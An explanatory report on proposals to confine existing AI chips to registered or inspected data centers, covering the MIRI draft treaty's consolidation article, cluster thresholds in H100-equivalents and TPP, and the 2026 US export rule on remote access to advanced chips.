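# Confining Existing AI Chips to Licensed or Inspected Data Centers

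## What does it mean to confine existing AI chips to approved data centers?

Confining AI chips to approved data centers is a proposed way to regulate AI by restricting where its hardware can run. An AI chip is a processor designed for, or well suited to, training and running AI models. Owners could run these chips, or at least more than a certain number of them, only in a data center that is registered with or licensed by an authority and open to its inspectors. People elsewhere would use the chips over a network.

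The proposal mainly concerns chips that manufacturers have already sold. Governments could require makers to build controls into future chips, but the chips now in server rooms lack them, so an authority that wants to count, monitor or switch off those chips needs another way to do it. The most detailed scheme is a draft treaty that no government has adopted, though the United States already uses parts of the idea in its export rules.

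### AI chips and large training runs

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists image rendering and the work of supercomputing centers among their essential tasks. A rule about AI chips can therefore cover machines that have never trained a model. The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley that favors halting the development of more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) concedes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. It therefore regulates the total computing capacity of a group of chips, however each one is labeled.

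Most proposals use Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as a yardstick. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, chips of that generation still power some of the largest AI data centers in the United States.

Training a large model takes many of these chips because it involves so much arithmetic. A model has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them repeatedly until the model performs well. The usual measure of this work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. If H100s do 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 32 of them would need about three years for that training. Ten thousand would need three or four days if coordinating them took no extra time.

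Chips used for training are linked because each works on its own share of the job while all of them adjust the same model, so they must constantly exchange the corrections they compute, known as gradients. Running a finished model, called inference, involves much less traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to the outside. The group could send out text for users, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. The chips in a training run don't all have to be in one building, however, and the same report warns that better methods of distributed training could let several sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, work together on a single training run.

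A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper. Confinement is therefore much easier to use as a restraint on training than on running models. Once somebody has trained a model so dangerous that nobody should run it freely, even a few chips matter, and the authority would have to cover very small owners.

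### Why not add the controls to chips already sold?

An on-chip mechanism is a feature in a chip's hardware or firmware that reports on the chip, limits it or disables it under rules its owner cannot easily change. One proposed mechanism would report the chip's location by exchanging messages with servers in known places. The delay in the chip's replies shows the maximum distance between the chip and each server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key so that the servers can verify which chip sent it.

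An owner who extracts the key can have another device answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. They expect remote location reports to require either newly made chips or a second processor installed beside each old one, probably with better protection against tampering either way. If an H100 in its owner's basement received only a software update, the owner would still control the machine and could attack the update. Installing extra hardware requires someone to visit the chip, and therefore to know where it is.

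Scher and colleagues conclude that gathering chips into declared facilities is currently the only feasible way to monitor them, short of destroying the existing stock. They do not treat this as permanent, because chips with mature and secure on-chip mechanisms could stay scattered. Meanwhile, the stock of chips without such mechanisms keeps growing, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). This report calls them legacy AI chips, although in the semiconductor trade a "legacy chip" is one made on an old manufacturing process. Barnett judges that tracking the production of new chips would be considerably easier than finding chips that buyers already have, because a small number of factories make nearly all the high-end ones.

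### Units: the H100-equivalent and TPP

Rules that cover many chip models need a common measure, such as the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Specification sheets often give a figure twice as high. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, for example, lists 1,979 trillion, which assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. The page notes that the value without sparsity is half that.

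US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance or TPP. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second and without sparsity, by the number of bits in each operation:

- One H100: 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP
- Sixteen H100s: 16 × 15,840 = 253,440 TPP
- Thirty-two H100s: 32 × 15,840 = 506,880 TPP

Multiplying by the number of bits keeps the score steady when a chip trades precision for speed. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so its 8-bit score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, almost the same as its 16-bit score of 15,840. The draft treaty uses the number 15,840 with two meanings. It is the TPP of one H100 and also the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second, because 16 happens to be both the number of bits and the number of chips at which the treaty's monitoring begins.

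TPP adds up across chips, so a regulator can apply it to a whole room. The need for a combined measure came up early in US export policy. An explainer by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that officials worried about Chinese companies training large models on greater numbers of slower chips, each below the original limit of 4,800 TPP. TPP leaves out some things that affect performance, such as memory. Nvidia's H200 is better than the H100 at running finished models because it has more and faster memory, but the two chips have the same processing die and therefore the same TPP.

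### Three arrangements, for one hospital

Suppose a hospital owns 32 H100s in four servers of eight, which would have cost about $1 million at 2025 prices. The hospital uses them to read scans and train small diagnostic models on patient records. A law confining its chips to approved sites could mean any of three things.

Under **registration in place**, the hospital keeps its servers in the basement and its patient records in the building. It declares how many chips it has and admits inspectors, who count them and may install cameras so that none can be removed unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin immediately, because such inspections require access but no new technology. Most of the burden falls on the inspectorate, which has to visit each hospital, university and small company on its list.

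**Hosting.** The hospital ships its four servers to an approved site run by someone else, still owns them, and works on them remotely. Data center companies sell a similar service called colocation. Scher and colleagues do not consider the requirement overly onerous, since people already use remote hardware in cloud computing. That comparison is fair for the remote connection but fits the rest of the hospital's position less well. A cloud customer ordinarily rents the provider's machine, whereas the hospital has already bought its chips and would now have to pay for space and power in another building and send patient records there.

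**Vetted providers only.** The hospital is not allowed to operate AI chips. It sells or gives up its servers and buys computing time from a cloud company that the authority has checked and approved. The authority can then concentrate on a limited number of companies, and it relies on them to know who their customers are.

| | Registration in place | Hosting | Vetted provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the computing | Hospital basement | Approved site | Provider's data center |
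| Owner of the chips | Hospital | Hospital | Normally the provider |
| Physical control | Hospital | Host | Provider |
| Whom the authority supervises | Hospital | Host, and the hospital as owner | Provider |

People confuse these arrangements because one word often covers more than one of them. Scher and colleagues use "centralization" both for large data centers, which would stay where they are in private hands under their draft, and for smaller groups of chips, which might have to move. How disruptive a law would be depends on this distinction. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are already in relatively few large data centers. Confinement could therefore require only registration and inspection for most of the world's AI computing capacity. The choice between the three arrangements matters in practice for the remaining chips, including the hospital's.

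### Licensing a site, an operator, a customer or a use

Whatever the arrangement, an authority also has to decide what its permission attaches to.

A site license covers a specific place. The hospital's license would cover its server room, and the hospital would have to apply again if it moved to a new building. An inspector can visit the site and check most of what matters, including the number of chips, the locks, and the connections between machines.

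An operator license belongs to an organization. The authority checks who owns the organization and whether it can keep its hardware secure, and may then let it run chips at several addresses. US export rules contain an example. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports a new license requirement for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

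Customer licensing depends on who gets the computing power. It is the main method used in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know that it will provide a large volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP, which is about 758 H100s, and adds that BIS looks beyond the direct customer to the company that customer serves. Two tenants renting identical racks in the same hall can therefore have different legal positions. This kind of rule would matter to the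 hospital only if it let outsiders use its chips, such as by renting them to a drug company at night, and even then its 32 chips amount to about 4 percent of the threshold.

Use licensing restricts what work the chips may do. The hospital might have permission to read scans and train diagnostic models but not to help train a large general-purpose model. BIS makes one such distinction by exempting commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes another, under which a license is also required to use remote access to train or supply models for companies from the restricted countries. Limits on use are the hardest of the four to check from outside, since a rack of chips looks much the same whatever it is computing. Telling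 one kind of work from another requires chip-use verification, with methods that range from measuring power and network traffic to rerunning part of a declared job.

One permission does not imply the others. An authority may know where the hospital's 32 chips are without knowing who logs in to them.

### Two aims

Proposals to control sites serve two different policies, and each needs different things from a data center.

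One policy is to limit AI development itself, through domestic law or by treaty. Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they describe as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They would ban training runs above a set size but let people keep using existing models. Barnett argues that governments with milder goals, such as slowing development or requiring certain safety techniques, would need largely the same mechanisms. For this purpose, the owner's nationality hardly matters. The authority must find every large group of chips, including those of its own companies and armed forces, and learn whether they are being used for prohibited training. Under a treaty, it must also convince rival governments, so foreign inspectors need access. The MIRI draft also seeks to gather chips in known places so that they are easier to watch and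 easier to strike in a crisis.

Export control has a narrower object, which is to keep particular foreign companies and governments from obtaining computing power based on American technology. For a long time that meant controlling shipments. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity lay outside its regulations because the seller ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. With the November rule BIS turned to the renting of chips as well. The rule can even reach hardware already in place: National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips installed at a foreign data center can come to need authorization if the operator begins supplying restricted customers. (The official text has "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", following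 an executive order. It means ordinary AI, not the superintelligence of the draft treaty.)

An export-control agency mostly needs to know who rents a site's machines, who owns the renter, and whether the chips went where the seller said they would. Checks of this kind are called know-your-customer checks and are common in banking. The United States requires them even of buyers in China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows certain chip sales there only if the recipient screens out unauthorized remote users.

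A data center could comply with one policy and violate the other. A site in Malaysia that declares every chip, admits inspectors daily and runs only finished models would comply with the draft treaty's limits on training, but it would break the US remote-access rule if it rented 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a US license. A site in Texas with only American customers could train the largest model yet attempted without breaking the remote-access rule, but the treaty would prohibit that training.

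## Which proposals would require it, and on what terms?

Article V of the MIRI draft, "Chip Consolidation", would require member countries to bring every sizable group of AI chips on their territory into facilities declared to an inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee the inspectorate, and either country could veto the inspectorate's decisions. Scher and colleagues published the text in November 2025 and describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 gives the same thresholds.

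### What Article V demands

The duty applies to a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect the machines that hold them, or if they work together on a job. Two servers with eight H100s each would stay outside the rule, but adding a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips under it. The hospital with 32 H100s in its basement would have a covered cluster, and so would the owner of a single GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized Nvidia server with 72 GPUs.

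A set of chips is also a covered cluster, whatever its speed, if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the total for sixteen H100s. Ten H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, would cross this threshold although they have the computing capacity of only ten H100s. The drafters included memory to make it harder to spread prohibited training across many small groups of chips.

Each country would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. By the same date it would give the inspectorate a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, which it would update at least every 90 days. Moving chips later, even within one country, would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until the inspectorate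 certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. Owners could not avoid these rules by splitting a cluster into smaller groups or rotating chips between sites.

Inspectors must also be able to reach every cluster, which the draft suggests should take no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A country may not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can monitor, and the inspectorate could order it to consolidate further. A small site might therefore have to close even after passing its inspections.

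Only some clusters would have to move. According to an appendix, sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents could become monitored facilities once they had the necessary security equipment, while clusters below 1,000 must move into a manageable number of secure sites. There is no separate rule for the sizes in between, except that chips must leave any facility that can't be adequately secured. The hospital, with only 32 chips, would have to use hosting.

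Chips moved to an approved site might still not be allowed to run. Under Article VII, operators must switch off chips if inspectors cannot establish that nobody is using them for prohibited work. The inspectorate could also slow the chips or the connections between them. The hospital might ship its servers away and then lose the use of them until verification methods improved. But the draft would let anyone, including the hospital, run existing models or carry out training below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without approval, and it names medical technology among the activities that could receive exemptions for larger training runs.

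### Why sixteen H100s?

Scher and colleagues chose sixteen partly to fit their limits on training. They would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the ban threshold in two years. People with undeclared chips could therefore do some training that the proposal would monitor, but prohibited training would take too long to be practical.

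The threshold is also meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab, which suggests that the burden would begin at about the level of academic research.

A lower threshold would be harder to enforce. The drafters expect authorities to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They concede that even a limit of sixteen will be challenging to enforce, yet they say it might have to fall to eight. Eight was the limit in the book that accompanies *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement, which calls that number "clearly-safe".

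Their remaining reason is that nobody could do much to advance AI with sixteen chips, provided that governments also banned research into better training methods. If methods stayed the same, the limit would seem extremely cautious, since sixteen H100s would take about 1,000 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, among the largest known in 2025. But the drafters cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for a little over six years, sixteen H100s could train an equally capable model in one year. To hold abilities to the level that sixteen chips can reach today, an authority would have to lower its limit to less than one H100 after three years. It would then be regulating home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

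Confining the chips would probably not stop this progress by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs past improvements in AI methods and calculates what fraction researchers could have made under various limits on computing. The results suggest that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Researchers could use their allowance more efficiently or run their hardware longer. The case for sixteen chips as a lasting threshold therefore depends on a research ban that is at least as contentious as Article V.

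### A deadline of 120 days and a schedule of two years

Article V gives countries 120 days to deal with every covered cluster, but the drafters' schedule for finding those clusters extends to two years. The schedule starts with the largest clusters, which could reach the training limit fastest and are the easiest to find.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time needed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target for registration |
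|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Authorities could meet the first targets only if they had prepared. Scher and colleagues want governments to track all clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect and to have facilities ready for the chips that must move. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centers to prevent chip smuggling. By day 100, every owner of a covered cluster should have reported it, and the authorities would spend the following months looking for unreported clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

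A country that kept to this schedule would miss the 120-day deadline for some of its smallest clusters. The drafters also admit that moving chips could take longer than finding them because it might first require building more data center space. As an alternative, they suggest staging the legal duty itself. Countries would have ten days to declare and consolidate data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and so on. This would match the duty more closely to what inspectors can do but give governments more time to hide chips.

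### Paying small owners to move

Scher and Thiergart take a softer approach to small owners, suggesting tax incentives or infrastructure support for those who co-locate their chips. They are concerned about small sites because a state secretly breaking an agreement might divide the work among many of them. They list centralizing existing chips among the measures that governments must start developing early.

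The MIRI draft also includes payments. Governments could buy chips outright or subsidize electricity for owners who keep their chips but house them in a monitored facility. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think such programs could account for a large fraction of consolidation within a country.

These proposals would not rely on payments alone, because some owners would refuse and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also would not ignore old chips until monitored new ones outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. These arguments are stronger for a treaty between rivals than for a domestic law. A government that mainly wanted to supervise hospitals and universities might get many of them to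 move their chips by offering cheap electricity and free rack space, but its rivals would have no reason to treat this as proof that it had declared every chip.

### Licensing the computing instead of moving the chips

Other plans to prevent superintelligence rely more on permission to use computing power than on where the chips are. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), which aims to hold off the risk of human extinction from AI for at least 20 years, would license developers and require approval before training. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes to keep AI below the level of superintelligence by capping the computing that goes into models. Developers would report their computing to a regulator, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later through cryptographic records attached to each model output. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al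 Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a "pause button" for AI development.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, collected the thresholds in these plans. The table converts the speeds to H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Licensing, reporting or monitoring begins | Speed limit | Limit on total training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | None | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
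| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s (about 100 H100-equivalents) | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s (about 10,100) | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s (about 1,010) | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s (about 101,000) | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | None | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

The speeds measure different things. Scher and colleagues count all the chips in a cluster, whether or not anyone is using them. Aguirre's thresholds concern how fast a model operates, so a data center with far more than 101,000 H100s could comply as long as no model output used computing at the prohibited rate. The H100 conversion shows the scale of his limits, which do not cap the size of a site.

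The totals in the last column help explain why only some plans need to cover small clusters. Sixteen H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two years but would need about 2,000 years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. An authority that allowed training up to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP could leave the chips in the hospital's basement where they are for now. MIRI's limit would prohibit a repeat of DeepSeek-V3's training, which the other three plans' limits on total training would allow.

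Al Ramiah and colleagues also disagree with the MIRI draft about what authorities can do with chips already sold. They propose offline licensing, which lets a chip perform a set amount of computing before it needs a new license. They think manufacturers could easily add this to existing chips through firmware updates and have it ready within a year. For the longer term, they favor limits built into tamper-proof hardware. In one design, each processor would count the computing behind a result and pass the count to the next processor. That design depends on hardware still in development, and users might get around it by splitting up their work.

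If firmware licenses worked reliably on old chips, there would be much less reason to move them. Scher and colleagues object that owners could simply decline the update and that the security of current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state. They still see some use for firmware against private evaders, for instance if manufacturers bundled location tracking with security patches that owners want. So a firmware license might control a hospital or a small company, but it would not reassure the American government about chips held by the Chinese government, or the reverse.

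Even for states, the claim that consolidation is the only feasible option applies only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing sufficiently secure on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years. They are optimistic that technicians could retrofit old chips in one or two years if authorities were already tracking them.

### How unusual is the requirement?

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared the measures in eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Only Scher and colleagues' draft lists consolidating chips into monitored facilities, which would require moving small clusters. Weaker controls are far more common. All but Aguirre's proposal include on-site inspectors, and all but Al Ramiah and colleagues' include a registry of chip locations. Most of the proposals therefore contain the main parts of a system for registering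 chips where they already are.

The count is a limited measure of expert opinion. The survey covers only proposals with detailed enforcement measures, and four of the eight are studies of verification methods that leave the terms of an agreement open. Koopmanschap also helped write one of the proposals. The survey gives Scher and Thiergart no mark for consolidation, even though they call for early work on centralizing existing chips.

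Koopmanschap and Barten include consolidation in the system they analyze so that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point if monitoring leaves doubts about what the chips are doing. They add that any other arrangement that detected and stopped violations would serve as well. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not legal and commercial obstacles, which are likely to be among the main difficulties in moving privately owned servers.

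### Who would hold the chips?

Some governments have preferred to choose which companies operate the chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a US export rule under which companies in many countries could import more AI chips if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards. The rule was meant to steer chips toward operators that officials could audit and to reduce the number that might reach China. It covered new exports and would not have moved chips already in place. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

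For an international agreement, the choice of inspectors is as sensitive as the choice of operators. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have created an International Superintelligence Agency under a council of 15 countries that decided most matters by majority vote. A developer that reported a training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could have gone ahead if the agency neither responded nor asked for more time within 30 days. The November text gives control to the United States and China. Inspectors from both countries must be on site and approve such a run in writing. A university in Brazil planning a run of that size would need signatures from an American and a Chinese official. This arrangement suits the two leading AI powers better than the countries they would ask to join.

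An international body could also do its own AI research. *Taking control* (2023) calls for a multinational institution that would study how to control very powerful AI and enforce a worldwide limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the same figure MIRI later chose. The paper refers to a design by Hausenloy and colleagues for a Multinational AGI Consortium. Such an institution would need computing power, but it would not have to take over the chips that companies and universities already own.

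The MIRI draft does not change who owns the chips while a country remains a member. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse centralized AI infrastructure, but argue that a private company with a superintelligence would hold far more dangerous power. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. Their argument will persuade only readers who share their view of where AI development is heading, and they describe the safeguards only in outline.

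Consolidation also leaves each government with a known stock of working chips on its territory. A government that abandoned the agreement could seize them and start training quickly. If the world had instead destroyed its chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of seizure to keep existing AI services running. To reduce it, they require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and either place its covered clusters under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. They also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and sites in third countries where other governments could confiscate the chips.

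## What do rules in force already demand of data centers that hold AI chips?

The United States regulates data centers in other countries through the chips it exports to them. None of its rules requires owners to gather existing chips into approved sites. The broadest rule, the remote-access rule of November 19, 2026, requires a license when a data center supplies a large amount of computing to companies from China and certain other countries. It does not limit how many chips an operator without such customers can keep, or where.

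BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, though the agency may revise it after reading public comments, due by January 19, 2027. The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on what may be exported and to whom. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

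### When a supplier needs a license

Section 744.24 covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a license to export these items, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they will go to a data center whose service to restricted companies exceeds a threshold. Whether a company is restricted depends on where it and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as restricted.

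Suppliers cannot protect themselves by asking no questions because, as Jones Day notes, "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS also expects suppliers to obtain a foreign data center's records of its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

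The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, added up across chips, converts to H100s as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6

The smallest number of H100s that exceeds the threshold is 758, which would cost about $24 million at the 2025 prices used for the hospital's servers. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, because the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a license as a low-volume order. The threshold is still about 47 times the 16 H100s at which the MIRI draft would begin to require consolidation.

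BIS counts the computing that restricted companies can use and ignores the rest of the site. Suppose an operator in Japan has 5,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a Chinese online retailer. The retailer's share is 11,088,000 TPP, so section 744.24 requires no license, although the whole site has more than six times the threshold. If the retailer rents another 60 chips, its share rises to 12,038,400 TPP and the license requirement applies.

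Putting the extra 60 chips in the operator's second data center, in South Korea, might not avoid the threshold, because BIS adds up computing across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to work as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves restricted customers from the rest. A retailer that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators would apparently stay below the threshold at all three.

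The law firms also describe the count differently for an operator with several restricted customers. WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted *companies* receive at a site, while Katten refers to computing supplied to *a* company. The difference would determine whether an operator with two Chinese customers renting 400 H100s each needs a license.

### What happens to chips already installed?

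Section 744.24 can apply to chips that arrived years ago. Suppose the Japanese operator imported its H100s lawfully in 2024 and takes on a Chinese customer for 1,000 of them in 2027. No hardware moves, but BIS treats the change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer within Japan, for which the operator needs a US license. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), this duty applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original export. A company that bought them secondhand has the same duty, and so does an American company running a data center abroad.

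The duty also applies when American chips are built into a foreign-made server. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but suppliers cannot use that exemption here. A supplier that ships chips without a license must tell the recipient that serving restricted companies above the threshold will require a license, which the recipient must apply for. The supplier must also keep a record of this notice.

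BIS had moved toward this position in stages. In earlier guidance, it warned suppliers about cloud companies that would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in restricted countries. Section 744.23, which remains in force, applies when a restricted company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data center's computing. It could therefore apply if the Chinese retailer rented 700 of a site's 1,000 H100s, even though that rental would be below the new threshold.

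On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that suppliers need a license to export advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies even when those companies are in other countries. That requirement dates from November 2023. The guidance also stated that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

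Less than six months later, BIS set a deadline for data centers that were already supplying "significant" computing to restricted companies before November 19. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

The legal basis for this deadline is unclear. BIS can call it a transfer when an operator signs a new Chinese customer, because the operator is changing how it uses its chips, but an operator that continues an old contract has changed nothing. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would release existing operators from, or define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. The operator's strongest reason to comply may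 be practical, since it will want newer chips and BIS can make it hard for suppliers to sell them to a company that ignored the deadline.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) also notes that BIS will decide applications case by case but has not explained which factors it will weigh, or what happens to an operator that applies on time but has no answer when the 90 days run out. In early December 2026 the deadline was more than two months away, so there was no record yet of how BIS would treat operators that missed it.

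### The recommender exception and the five countries

The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the customer designed the system exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and uses it only for that. A system doesn't qualify if it generates text, images or software, or incorporates a model that can. The Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show each shopper, but it would lose the exemption if it used a language model to write the descriptions. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report to BIS the customer's name, the amount of computing and the checks carried out.

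The same rule separately requires a license for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries to prohibited users higher than normal. A supplier would generally need a license to sell 32 H100s to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur, even though so few chips would be far below the remote-access threshold. The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so a university in Bangkok could need authorization to sell its used H100s to a Thai company, though not to keep using them as before.

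Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt from the five-country requirement if the supplier files monthly reports identifying the parties and destinations. The first reports are due December 1, 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). They tell BIS where newly shipped chips are going even when it does not require a license. The reports resemble part of the register in the MIRI draft, but they omit chips already in those countries.

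BIS may add more countries to the list. It also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion and has raised the possibility of import restrictions against them. Companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List, which names organizations that suppliers generally cannot sell to without a license.

### What the rule leaves alone

The remote-access license restricts which customers an operator can serve. It does not limit the number of chips at a site, and it does not require registration or foreign inspectors. The hospital can keep its 32 H100s in its basement. The operator of 100,000 H100s can also keep them where they are if restricted companies use fewer than 758 of them and it obtains any other licenses it needs.

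The threshold also permits more training than a treaty against advanced AI could allow. At half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, the rate Scher and colleagues assume, 757 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 46 days and would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over two weeks. A Chinese company renting that many chips at a large foreign site could stay below the threshold throughout, because BIS counts the rented hardware's maximum speed, not the total computation it performs.

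Data centers in the United States also seem to fall outside the new license. WilmerHale describes it as covering hardware sent to foreign countries or transferred within them, and a Texas site that buys its chips domestically exports nothing. For export control, this gap is smaller than it may appear because US authorities have other powers over companies in Texas.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have extended its authority to cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS can impose all parts of the rule under existing law. A foreign operator that never exported anything could argue that renting out a machine is still a service, as BIS once advised. If that argument succeeded, the controls on shipping new chips could remain while the duties on chips already installed ended.

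### Approving the data center itself

For two years the regulations also contained a program that came closer to a system of approved sites. BIS created the Data Center Validated End User program in October 2024. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes it as a way to speed exports to "preapproved trusted end users" in specified countries. Once BIS had approved a data center, US suppliers could ship to it under a general authorization instead of applying for a license each time.

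BIS examined the data center as well as its owner. Applicants had to explain their physical security, protection against network intrusion, and supply chains. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". The program provided for on-site reviews by US officials. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* adds that operators had to file reports specific to data centers, and that the regulations would list each approved center by name and location.

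In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule divided the program into a universal authorization, for companies from the United States and close allies, and a national one for others. Baseline security obligations were to apply from January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Under the conditions for universal status in a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile from August 2026, a holder had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under its authorization. Certain companies could also place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside a group of favored countries.

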